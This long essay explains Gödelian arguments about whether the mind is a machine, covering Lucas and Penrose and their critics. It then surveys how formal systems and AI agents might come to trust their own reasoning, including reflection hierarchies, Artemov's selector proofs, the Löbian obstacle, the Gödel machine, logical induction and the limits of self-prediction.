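Gödel also explained what it would be like if the human mind were the machine F. We could never know with mathematical certainty that everything F proves is true, because we would then know that F is consistent and would have proved something that F does not prove. The mind would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning" and would mistake this inability for boundlessness. It would find Lucas's argument very convincing because it could go beyond any system it recognised as correct, and it would never recognise that F, the one system it could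 not go beyond, was correct.

Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, similarly concluded that the argument against mechanism fails, but that if a computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works. Gödel was more specific, telling Wang that in that case we would either not know precisely which machine we are or not know that it works correctly. Under Reinhardt's theorem, a truthful machine has the same two alternatives.

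Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove it. He also argued that each side of the disjunction counts against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it cannot be just the working of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. This last claim is doubtful, since people invented chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

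The disjunction concerns an idealised mind. Koellner shows that it follows from the laws of epistemic arithmetic once a symbol for truth is added. In that theory the mind knows every logical truth, most of which have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants the idealisation because it can only help Lucas's side. Even so, Reinhardt proved that these laws are compatible with the mind being a machine, so no argument that relies on them alone can show that it isn't one. Real people produce only finitely many proofs, and some program could print them all, so the disjunction tells us little about how actual people differ from actual machines.

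### Penrose's first argument

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a course on mathematical logic at Cambridge in 1952–53. Penrose (1996) recalled that his views had been close to what people now call strong AI until the theorem changed his mind. He defended the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Penrose's first argument resembles Lucas's but is more careful. He claims that mathematicians do not find out what is true by following an algorithm they could know to be sound. His critics largely accept this, because Gödel had already said that we could not know such an algorithm to be correct. They disagree with him about whether we might be following a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

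Penrose thinks this implausible. He argues that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we could inspect its axioms and rules. The axioms would seem true to us, and we would be unlikely to rely on rules we doubted, so we would conclude that F is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that F might be a program that simulates a whole brain. The program would take in a statement, run for a while and answer "yes" or "no". Craig's trick turns the output of such a program into a set of axioms, but these axioms may be as complicated as the brain itself. We can use a reliable procedure without being able to confirm from its description that it is reliable.

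Penrose replied that he had called this very far-fetched, not logically impossible. The algorithm would have to deal correctly with questions that the usual axioms of set theory leave open, and such questions played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which was later useful in mathematics. This seems reasonable, but a mechanist can say the same about a general capacity for computation. The evolutionary argument therefore works only if we already have reason to think that understanding isn't computation.

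Penrose also rejects Turing's suggestion that mistakes make the difference. Mathematicians sometimes go wrong, but they can correct their errors, and he says they measure themselves against an ideal standard of proof. The correction may take a while. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the computer scientist Drew McDermott's example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years before anybody found the error. Even if there is an ideal standard that no machine could fully meet, people may be machines that approach it imperfectly. Penrose admits that this "may perhaps seem not unreasonable", but asks how a machine could come to strive for such an ideal.

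### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complained that almost none of his reviewers had discussed the central new argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. He had put its essentials in a dialogue between a man and an advanced robot, which Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, describes as a summary of the surrounding 200 pages. The new argument does not require me to recognise F as sound by inspecting it. In Penrose's 1996 version it goes like this:

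1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures everything I can establish by mathematical reasoning.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". On our supposition this statement is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true.
5. I have just shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. Since F captures my reasoning, F proves this conditional.
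6. F′ contains F and the statement "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
7. By Gödel's theorem, a sound F′ cannot prove G(F′). So I am not F.

I don't need to know that I am the formal system F, since I only suppose it and then derive a contradiction. If the argument works, it applies to any formal system that someone might show me, including one discovered by studying my brain.

Chalmers took this argument much more seriously than the first, but thought Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Let B(A) mean that I believe A with complete certainty. Suppose B meets the three conditions that Löb used for provability, and I am certain that I don't believe 0 = 1. Gödel's method gives a sentence equivalent to the statement that I don't believe that sentence. The derivation of his second theorem, with B in place of □, then gives a contradiction. This contradiction doesn't depend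 on my being a machine. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot be completely certain of it.

McCullough used the same reasoning to show that being non-computable would not free us from Gödel's theorem. If we add every true sentence of arithmetic to the usual axioms of set theory, no program can list the theorems of the resulting system, but a formula of set theory can define them. The system therefore cannot prove its own Gödel sentence or its own consistency. McCullough thought that if Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out any mathematical description of the mind, computable or not.

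Chalmers's conclusion is a little too strong. His derivation treats belief as a formula about code numbers, but Carlson's machine can know that it is consistent because it cannot translate "I know" into arithmetic. Certainty about one's own consistency is therefore not contradictory by itself, but it becomes so when combined with enough knowledge of how one's beliefs work. McCullough likewise concludes that the better we understand our own reasoning, the less certain we can be that it is sound.

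Penrose replied to both that he needs only a limited kind of self-trust. He restricts the argument to P-sentences, his term for statements that a particular program never halts. He imagines a mind that is right about every P-sentence and asserts nothing else. Such a mind can privately believe that all its assertions are true. No program can list its beliefs, so the sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this" is not a P-sentence, and the contradiction does not arise. For a machine, that sentence would be a P-sentence, so Penrose still blames the contradiction on computability.

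His example shows that a non-computable mind could trust itself about P-sentences, but not that human minds are like this. We have no evidence that anyone is right about every P-sentence, or could be.

The restriction also breaks the argument. Suppose F contains only my P-sentences. Then F′ is sound if I am F. But "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" is not a P-sentence, so F does not contain it, and we have no reason to think that F′ proves G(F′). Suppose instead that F contains all my reasoning, but I vouch only for its P-sentences. Then F′ may be unsound, even though "I am F" is true. For example, if we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, all the P-sentences the new system proves are true. But if we also add the true statement that PA is consistent, the system becomes contradictory and proves every P-sentence, including the false ones.

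Penrose's argument requires him to vouch for everything in F, including statements about the truth of everything in F. He therefore needs a concept of truth that applies to sentences about truth, which easily produces the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that the argument's premises are inconsistent if the concepts of truth and knowability are unrestricted. If we restrict them in the usual ways, either the reasoning becomes invalid or it needs assumptions that a mechanist doesn't have to accept. The logician Per Lindström also judged the argument inconclusive, though he thought the exact reason was less clear.

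### From non-computability to consciousness

Penrose holds that mathematical understanding is not computable. Since the brain is a physical object, he concludes that some physical process in it must be non-computable too. Known physics does not seem to include such a process, so he expects a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity to describe one. He proposes that the process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and believes that consciousness arises there.

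Even a successful Gödelian argument would be about behaviour, in particular about which mathematical statements people can come to assert. Chalmers distinguishes three questions that Penrose tends to run together:

- What does it take to simulate what a person does?
- What does it take to produce conscious experience?
- What does it take to explain conscious experience?

If Penrose's argument worked, it would show that computation is not enough to simulate a person, but not that the missing physical process produces experience. A machine containing such a process might prove theorems that no program can prove and still feel nothing. The process would not explain experience either. Chalmers finds it just as mysterious how quantum events in microtubules could give rise to experience as how computation could. He thinks the right computation would produce consciousness, but that neither a computational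 nor a physical account alone can explain it.

Some also doubt the biology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stanley Klein's objection that quantum effects would be hard to find in the activity leading up to a nerve cell's firing, because the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland also attacked the microtubule proposal, which Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff. Penrose and Hameroff accused them of misleading arguments and factual errors. Penrose says he has reasons for his physical and biological ideas apart from Gödel's theorem, so they could be right even if his logical argument fails, but they would then need evidence from physics and biology.

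### The argument since 2000

The Gödelian argument still has defenders. Penrose presented it again at a meeting for Gödel's centenary in 2006 and published that version in 2011. The philosopher Storrs McCall took a different approach in 1999, arguing that people can distinguish truth from provability, whereas for a Turing machine the two must coincide. Gaifman found a technical oversight in McCall's paper and thought that McCall's case would be more forceful without the oversight but would still fail. Jon Cogburn and Jason Megill argued in 2010 that if intuitionism is correct, the mind cannot be a Turing machine. Intuitionism holds that a mathematical statement is true only if one can prove it, a view few mathematicians share.

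The most detailed recent work examines whether Penrose's second argument can be stated without paradox. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can express it in a straightforward way. He also constructs a theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism. This is probably the defenders' best result, but Stern finds the argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory.

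Gödel hoped that a good solution to the paradoxes about truth would give "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this hope in a system where truth can be ascribed to sentences that are themselves about truth. The system proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid there, and the system can neither prove nor refute either side of the disjunction. Koellner also gives reasons to believe that no plausible change to the theory of truth would alter this.

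## How a system can come to trust its own reasoning

People rely on systems that cannot prove their own consistency. Mathematicians use Peano arithmetic (PA) every day, and *Truth and Turing* remarks that hardly anyone would if they thought it inconsistent. Accepting a system therefore seems to commit a person to accepting its consistency. A machine can gain some of this confidence in several ways, but each requires it to give something up.

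### Climbing to stronger systems

The simplest remedy is to add Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, as a new axiom. If T is sound, the new system is also sound, and it proves that T is consistent. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing proposed repeating this step without end. Stage 0 is PA, and each finite stage after it adds the consistency of the stage before. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the consistency of stage ω, and the process continues through the ordinals. Turing asked whether every problem has a solution at some stage, but warned in a footnote that the situation was "not quite so simple".

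One can also add more than consistency at each stage. The local reflection principle for T consists of the promises

□A → A, for every sentence A.

Con(T) is the promise for A = ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T already proves such a promise only if it proves A, so most of these promises are new to T. The uniform reflection principle applies to formulas with a gap for a number:

for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

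Uniform reflection is stronger because it combines infinitely many cases. T may be able to prove that each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on has a proof in T, without being able to prove "φ(x) for every x". Adding uniform reflection to T makes that general statement provable.

Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "program p never halts", there is a version of stage ω + 1 that proves it. This doesn't let a machine settle Goldbach's conjecture by going to that stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives a simplified version of the proof that shows why. We can describe a collection of axioms as all the axioms of PA, plus 0 = 1 if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A program can list these axioms by printing those of PA while it tests even numbers. If the conjecture is true, the description picks out exactly the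 axioms of PA.

PA proves that Goldbach's conjecture is true if the axioms described in this way are consistent, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. So anyone who adds the axiom "PA is consistent", with PA described this way, can prove the conjecture in one line. But to know that the description fits PA, they must already know the conjecture is true.

Turing kept the ordinary description of PA and used the same trick at stage ω, where a program has to list all the earlier stages and many different programs can do so. His program lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while it searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, it lists stage ω + 1 instead. Stage ω would then include a system that proves the consistency of stage ω, so by Gödel's second theorem stage ω would be inconsistent. If stage ω is consistent, then, there is no counterexample. Stage ω + 1 has the consistency of stage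 ω as an axiom, so it proves that there is no counterexample.

A program can construct such a description for any statement of this kind, whether or not the statement is true. If the statement is false, the supposed stage ω is inconsistent, and a machine that adopted it would print every sentence. The machine therefore needs to tell correct descriptions of stages from incorrect ones, which is much harder than solving the halting problem. Even a list of all the truths of arithmetic would not be enough to do it.

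Local reflection does not yield every truth of the form "for every x there is a y such that..." (for instance, that a certain program halts on every input), although Turing hoped it would. It falls short because everything proved at any stage already follows from PA together with the true statements that particular programs never halt. In 1962 Feferman showed that with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage before ω^(ω^(ω+1)), if one chooses the descriptions suitably.

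In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger gave simpler proofs of the theorem and found how many stages each kind of sentence needs. For a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z...", ω + 1 stages are enough. But Feferman's theorem has the same circularity as Turing's, since recognising a suitable stage is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

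Some routes through the stages, if fixed in advance and followed, lead to every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), these routes are extremely hard even to define, and Feferman himself stressed that the result has limited significance for what we can know. Other routes go through all the ordinals that a program can describe and still miss some true statements about programs that never halt, according to *Consistency of formal systems*, a posting on a logic mailing list.

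Climbing from one system to the next is still useful when the stages are described naturally, without hiding a conjecture in them. The number of stages needed to reach a system then measures that system's strength. A machine that moves from T to T plus uniform reflection can trust what it proved in T, and it gains new theorems. But it cannot prove the consistency of its current system, even if a program governs the whole climb.

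### Weakening the system

The logician Dan Willard took the opposite approach and looked for systems weak enough to assert their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic, and Willard found that the critical part is the statement that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product.

In Dan Willard's systems, subtraction and division are the basic operations, and addition and multiplication are relations defined from them. Such a system can verify any particular product, such as 3 times 4 equals 12, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. It can describe its own proofs, but it cannot carry out the general construction of self-referential sentences that Gödel's argument requires.

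Multiplication matters, roughly, because it produces long numbers quickly. Doubling 2 twenty times gives a number with 22 binary digits, while squaring it twenty times gives one with more than a million. In a system with multiplication, a short proof can therefore show that there is a number whose digits would take far more room than the proof, and codes for formulas and proofs need that room.

Willard then adds an axiom saying that the whole system, including this axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA produces a contradiction, but in Willard's systems the axiom is true, provided that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. These systems can also include, as axioms, any true statements that given programs never halt, so they can contain a lot of mathematics.

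Small additions to the system can break this result, though. The axiom refers to proofs of a restricted kind, called semantic tableaux, which search systematically for a way to make a sentence false and do not use lemmas. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that these versions of Willard's result fail once one adds the assumption that multiplication of whole numbers is total. They survive if one instead adds a form of floating-point multiplication, the approximate kind that computers use, which keeps only the leading digits. The title of one of Willard's papers, listed in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), refers to the "partial respects" in which such a system can verify its own consistency.

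The machine may also not gain much confidence. It can prove its consistency in one line, but only because that statement is an axiom. Our reason to believe the axiom is Willard's proof, which uses ordinary arithmetic, and a machine confined to his system cannot follow that proof.

### Proving consistency one derivation at a time

Artemov keeps all of PA but replaces Con(PA) with the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves each C(n), but he agrees that this isn't enough for PA to prove its consistency, since somebody also has to show within PA that all these proofs exist. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore defined a selector proof, which has two parts:

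- a program s, the selector, which turns any number n into a proof of the nth statement in the series;
- a single finite proof in PA that s succeeds for every n.

Artemov argues that mathematicians use such proofs all the time. One example is the law that X implies not-not-X. PA has no single sentence that asserts this for every sentence X, but there is a recipe that turns any X into a proof of the law for X, and it is easy to show that the recipe always works. If that counts as proving the law in arithmetic, he says, the same kind of proof should count for consistency.

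The computer scientist Moshe Vardi gave Artemov a simple example in 2021, using the stages that Turing introduced. Let PA^ω be the combination of all the finite stages. Any derivation in PA^ω is finite, so it uses axioms from some finite stage n. The consistency of stage n is itself an axiom of PA^ω, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Vardi asked what was wrong with this argument as a proof, in PA^ω, that PA^ω is consistent. Artemov answered that nothing was wrong. The argument is a selector proof, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out because it does not derive the formula Con(PA^ω).

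The selector for PA itself is more complicated, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. It therefore cannot simply show that every line of a derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is not. But some formulas define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, measured by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. The selector uses them as follows.

1. Given a derivation D, find a level n that is at least as high as the complexity of every line in D.
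2. Write down the formula Tr_n, which defines truth for sentences up to level n.
3. Prove in PA that the axioms used in D satisfy Tr_n and that each rule of proof preserves this property, so that every line of D has it.
4. Prove in PA that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_n. Therefore 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

PA can prove that this program always succeeds. If we write "t : A" for "t codes a proof of A in PA", the result is

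PA ⊢ for every x, s(x) : C(x).

The step from the existence of these proofs to Con(PA) would need uniform reflection, which PA lacks.

For a particular number n, the step is harmless. PA can compute s(n), check that it is a proof of C(n), and repeat the proof. In general, for any given t and A, PA proves that if t is a proof of A, then A. Gödel suggested this explicit form of reflection in 1938.

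### What the series leaves out

In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck argued that this kind of consistency is too easy to prove. Such consistency means that for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Even a weak part of PA can prove that this holds for every system T that contains Robinson arithmetic. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, n is not a proof of 0 = 1, and T can confirm that by checking n. So the claim also holds for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom, which is plainly inconsistent.

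Artemov (2019) answered in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck had mistaken a technical notion, which Artemov had himself criticised, for Artemov's real proposal. Heck replied that Artemov's proof was simply an informal proof of the same claim.

In his 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov describes a selector that uses Heck's trick. Given x, it tests whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If so, it derives C(x) from that contradiction, and otherwise it verifies C(x) directly. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, but its success would give no evidence about whether PA is consistent. Artemov excludes the selector by requiring a sound informal argument behind the formal proof. He points out that Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement, since we can tell that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not only by understanding the formulas.

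That is a fair reply, but it means the formal proof alone doesn't establish trust. A person can find Artemov's argument convincing because its axioms are true. Someone who doubts PA will also doubt the principles behind step 3, since these come from PA. Artemov says that trust in infinitely many derivations reduces to checking one finite certificate. But checking the certificate shows only that it is a correct proof in PA, and we still have to trust PA to believe what it proves.

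Artemov's reason for rejecting Con(PA) is also open to question. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of larger structures with extra, infinitely large elements. In some of these structures, an extra element behaves like a code for a proof of 0 = 1, although it matches no real proof. Artemov concludes that "for every x" in Con(PA) covers more than we intend. But the same extra elements affect every general statement in PA, and nobody objects to stating that x + y = y + x for every x and y. Con(PA), read as a statement about ordinary numbers, means exactly that no proof of 0 = 1 exists.

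The method also has mathematical limits. Gödel's theorem rules out a selector proof of PA's consistency in which all the proofs s(n) use axioms from one fixed finite set. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of any system that contains PA and Con(PA). In *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), Gadsby calls this a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but shows that PA has selector proofs of the consistency of infinitely many sound systems stronger than itself. Artemov's talk *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA* (2025) extends his claim to a broad class of systems that includes ordinary set theory.

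Artemov thinks his result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI that verifies itself. But a machine that must decide whether to rely on proofs that do not exist yet still needs a general guarantee, which the selector does not provide.

### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a situation in which a machine needs such a promise. They asked whether an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action meets its goal could build a successor that follows the same rule. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" when it reproduces its own design in this way. The difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found is now known as the Löbian obstacle.

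Suppose machine A controls the gate of a dam. It changes the gate's setting only if it can prove in a system T that the lake will stay below the top of the wall. The engineers offer to replace A with a faster machine, B, which uses T and follows the same rule. Approving B is itself an action, so A needs a proof in T that B will keep the lake below the top. Let S(b) mean that setting b is safe at a given time and with given sensor readings. A might try to reason as follows.

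1. If B chooses b, then □S(b), because B acts only on proofs.
2. □S(b) → S(b), because whatever T proves is true.
3. If B chooses b, then S(b).

A can prove line 1 by studying B's program. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if it already proves S(b). So A can approve B by this argument only if it can prove, for each setting B might choose, that the setting is safe. If the sensors can give 1,000 different readings every hour, there are 10^72 possible sequences of readings in a day, and A would have to deal with them all in advance, even though it was building B to leave such decisions until the readings arrive.

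A cannot avoid this by proving that B will never find a proof for an unsafe setting either, because there is no sentence that a consistent T can prove to be unprovable in T. If B has a time limit, A could in principle run B's whole search for every possible reading, but A would then be doing all of B's work.

The engineers could give A a stronger system, T with a reflection principle for T. A can then prove line 2 and approve B, which still uses T. But B cannot approve a successor that also uses T. If B is to have a successor, B needs a reflection principle for some weaker system, which the successor has to use. To allow for ten generations, the engineers have to start with ten layers of reflection, and the last machine cannot approve an equal. (The hierarchies of machines that vouch for one another have the same shape.)

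None of this implies that B is dangerous. A can prove that if T is sound, then B is safe, and an engineer who accepts T can conclude that both machines are safe. The obstacle affects an agent that is allowed to act only on unconditional proofs in its own system.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a similar design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It begins with one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its surroundings, the reward it should maximise and its own complete code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it proves that switching to the new code now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. Schmidhuber argued that such a rewrite is the best one available, given the axioms, because continuing to search would still allow any later rewrite.

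The Gödel machine doesn't always need line 2. It only compares the new code with the old, so it could approve a version of itself that makes the same decisions with less electricity, without proving that the decisions are good. It can also approve a faster sorting routine by analysing the routine directly. The obstacle returns if the new code will make different decisions based on proofs it hasn't found yet, because the machine must then show that conclusions from its own axioms will be true. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his machine would have to ignore improvements whose value it could not prove.

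### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent doesn't have to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true. But its reasoning can still refer to itself, so one first has to show that an agent can have consistent probabilities about its own probabilities.

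Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász did this in 2013. They added to arithmetic a symbol P for the probability that the agent assigns to a sentence. These probabilities follow the usual laws, and every theorem has probability 1. The agent also satisfies a reflection principle of a new kind: for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then the agent assigns probability 1 to "a < P(⌜A⌝) < b".

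So the agent knows each of its probabilities to any desired precision, but it need not know the exact value. This is just enough to deal with the paradoxes. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜D⌝) < 1/2".

- If P(D) is less than 1/2, the agent is certain that it is less than 1/2. This is what D says, so P(D) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If P(D) is greater than 1/2, the agent is certain of that. It is then certain that D is false, so P(D) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

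So P(D) is exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that the value lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it gives even odds on whether the value is below 1/2. Christiano and his colleagues proved that probabilities with all these properties exist. But no program can compute them, because they assign 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything it refutes, and no program can separate these two kinds of sentence in every case.

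### Logical induction

A program can approach such probabilities gradually. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed how in *Logical Induction* (2016) by treating probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. On day n, the program sets a price P_n(A) between 0 and 1 for a share that is worth 1 if the sentence A is true and nothing if A is false. Meanwhile, another program lists more and more theorems of PA. A trader is any reasonably fast program that buys and sells these shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

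Suppose PA proves every sentence in some easily recognised series, but the proofs take a long time to appear. If the prices of these sentences stayed low, a trader could keep buying shares in them and profit when the proofs appeared. The prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern before the proofs are available. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this by simulating more and more traders and setting prices at which their combined trades don't make a profit.

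The same argument applies to sentences about the prices themselves, since traders could easily profit from a program that kept mispricing them. This leads to a theorem on introspection, which covers any series of sentences A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, and bounds a_n and b_n, that a fast program can produce together. If the price of A_n on day n lies between its bounds with a small margin, which may shrink towards zero, the price of the statement that it does so approaches 1 as n grows. The price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 1/2" approaches 1/2.

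There is also a theorem about trust in later beliefs. Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let p be a probability. Let I be a number that measures whether the price of A_n on day f(n) is above p. It is 0 if the price is p or less, 1 if the price is clearly above p, and somewhere in between in a narrow band just above p. Write E_n for the average value that the program expects on day n. Then

E_n(A_n × I) ≳ p × E_n(I),

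where A_n counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to nothing as n grows. Roughly, if we ask the program how likely A_n is, given that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of A_n, it will eventually answer at least 95 per cent. (If the program thinks it very unlikely that it will ever be so confident, both sides are close to zero and the theorem tells us little.)

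The paradoxes make the narrow band necessary. Let A_n be the sentence "on day f(n), my price for this sentence will be below 1/2". Given that the later price is exactly 1/2, the program should assign A_n a probability close to zero instead of deferring to its later self. But if it is given only that the later price is extremely close to 1/2, it assigns A_n a probability of about 1/2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to one's future beliefs.

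In the dam example, suppose B will continue the calculation that A began. If B later becomes 99 per cent confident that a setting is safe, A can treat it as about 99 per cent likely to be safe without checking it. Trusting beliefs in this way doesn't yet provide a rule for choosing actions. Demski and colleagues have so far only sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected reward would keep their design.

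A logical inductor also gives up the certainty that proofs provide. A hundred theorems of a sound system are all true, but if each of 100 decisions has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.6 per cent. The probability that the inductor assigns to PA being consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, although the inductor does learn to expect no contradiction within any number of steps that a fast program can specify.

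The most serious gap is that the theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit but give no bound on how large n must be. No program could compute such a bound for every sentence. Suppose a program M could always find a day after which the price of a sentence stays within 1/4 of its final value, and then answered "high" or "low" depending on whether the price on that day was above 1/2. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "M answers 'low' about R". If M answers "low", PA can prove R by checking M's calculation, so the final price of R is 1 and M should have answered "high". If M answers "high", PA can refute R in the same way, so the final price is 0 and M is wrong again.

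A logical inductor may still be badly wrong about itself on any particular day, and it has no general way to tell whether it is. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

| Approach | What the system gains | What it gives up or still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding consistency or reflection at each stage | Proof that earlier stages are trustworthy, and new theorems | Proof that its current stage is consistent, and a way of recognising correct descriptions of later stages |
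| Dropping the totality of multiplication | An axiom, true if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, that states its own consistency for a restricted kind of proof | Proof that every two numbers have a product, and its own means of justifying the axiom |
| Proving consistency one derivation at a time | A method that provably yields a consistency proof for each derivation | The general statement Con(PA), and a formal test that inconsistent systems would fail |
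| Approving successors by proof | Certainty about successors that use a weaker system | Approval of successors that make new decisions with the same system |
| The Gödel machine | Rewrites that it can prove to be worthwhile | Worthwhile rewrites whose value it cannot prove |
| Probabilities that satisfy a reflection principle | Knowledge of its own probabilities to any chosen precision | Exact knowledge of them, and a program that can compute them |
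| Logical induction | Beliefs about its own beliefs that become accurate, and trust in its later beliefs | Certainty, and any guarantee of when the beliefs will be accurate |

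## Predicting one's own behaviour with limited time and memory

A machine that has its own code may still be unable to foresee its own behaviour, even though its code and inputs together determine everything it will do. It has to compute the forecast with the same processor and memory that it uses for everything else, and the forecast may change what it does.

### A program that defies its forecast

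Suppose a robot has to turn left or right at a junction. A forecaster F is a program that takes the code of any robot and outputs "left" or "right". By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a robot program C with these steps:

1. Obtain the code of this program.
2. Run F on that code.
3. If F outputs "left", turn right. If F outputs "right", turn left.

Whatever F outputs about C is wrong. This is Turing's halting argument applied to turning instead of halting, and it holds for every F.

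The robot's behaviour depends on how F works. If F simulates the robot step by step, it simulates C, which runs F, which simulates another copy of C, and so on. F then never produces a forecast, and the robot stays at the junction forever. If F instead stops after 1,000 steps and outputs "left" by default, the robot turns right soon afterwards. An engineer can forecast this turn correctly by running C for a little longer than that on another computer. C is deterministic and other programs can predict it, but the forecaster that C consults must fail.

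### Forecasts that reach the agent

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully predict itself, even in a deterministic world. According to Takács, Popper derived this from Gödel's work, and Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay later took up the argument in discussions of free will.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictability. A universe has external predictability if an observer outside it could in principle work out all its future states, and embedded predictability if some part of the universe could do so. Determinism implies external predictability, but it doesn't imply embedded predictability, because a predictor inside the universe may be connected to a device that reads its prediction and does the opposite.

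Scriven imagined a person whose main aim is to avoid being predicted. The person works out what the predictor will forecast and then does something else. The predictor has to finish simulating the person, including the person's calculation about the predictor, to forecast correctly, and the person has to finish simulating the predictor to escape. They can't both finish first, so the example shows that at least one of them runs out of time, not that people are unpredictable.

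MacKay considered an observer who knows the exact state of a person's brain and uses it to predict a choice the person will make. Believing the prediction would change the person's brain in a way the prediction had not taken into account. MacKay concluded that the person is not obliged to accept the prediction before making the choice, even if the observer is right to believe it, and that the person is therefore free.

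The observer could try to allow for the effect of announcing the forecast, though. A robot that hears a forecast before it turns can respond in four ways: turn left regardless, turn right regardless, do as forecast, or do the opposite. Only a robot that does the opposite would make every announced forecast wrong. If the robot turns left regardless, it would be right to accept the forecast "left" and wrong to reject it. MacKay's argument shows that an agent's hearing a forecast can make it outdated, but this need not happen with every choice.

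The physicist Seth Lloyd connected these arguments with computation. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, calls anything that takes in information and produces a yes or no answer a decider, and counts even a thermostat. He asks whether a program could forecast, for every decider and every question, whether the answer will be yes, no or nothing at all. By the halting argument, no program can. He then proposes that a decider ask itself:

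- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate?
- Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to everything except the last question will probably believe that it has free will. Lloyd adds that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, but this goes too far, because the theorem shows only that a decider cannot predict all of its decisions, and many are easy to predict. In Lloyd's own example, he used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length, feeling that he might order anything, while his wife knew that he would have the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did. He could have predicted this too by remembering his previous lunches.

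### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost everything that a program computes. His theorem applies to a property of programs if

- some programs have the property and others lack it, and
- any two programs that give the same results on all inputs either both have it or both lack it. (Running forever counts as a result here.)

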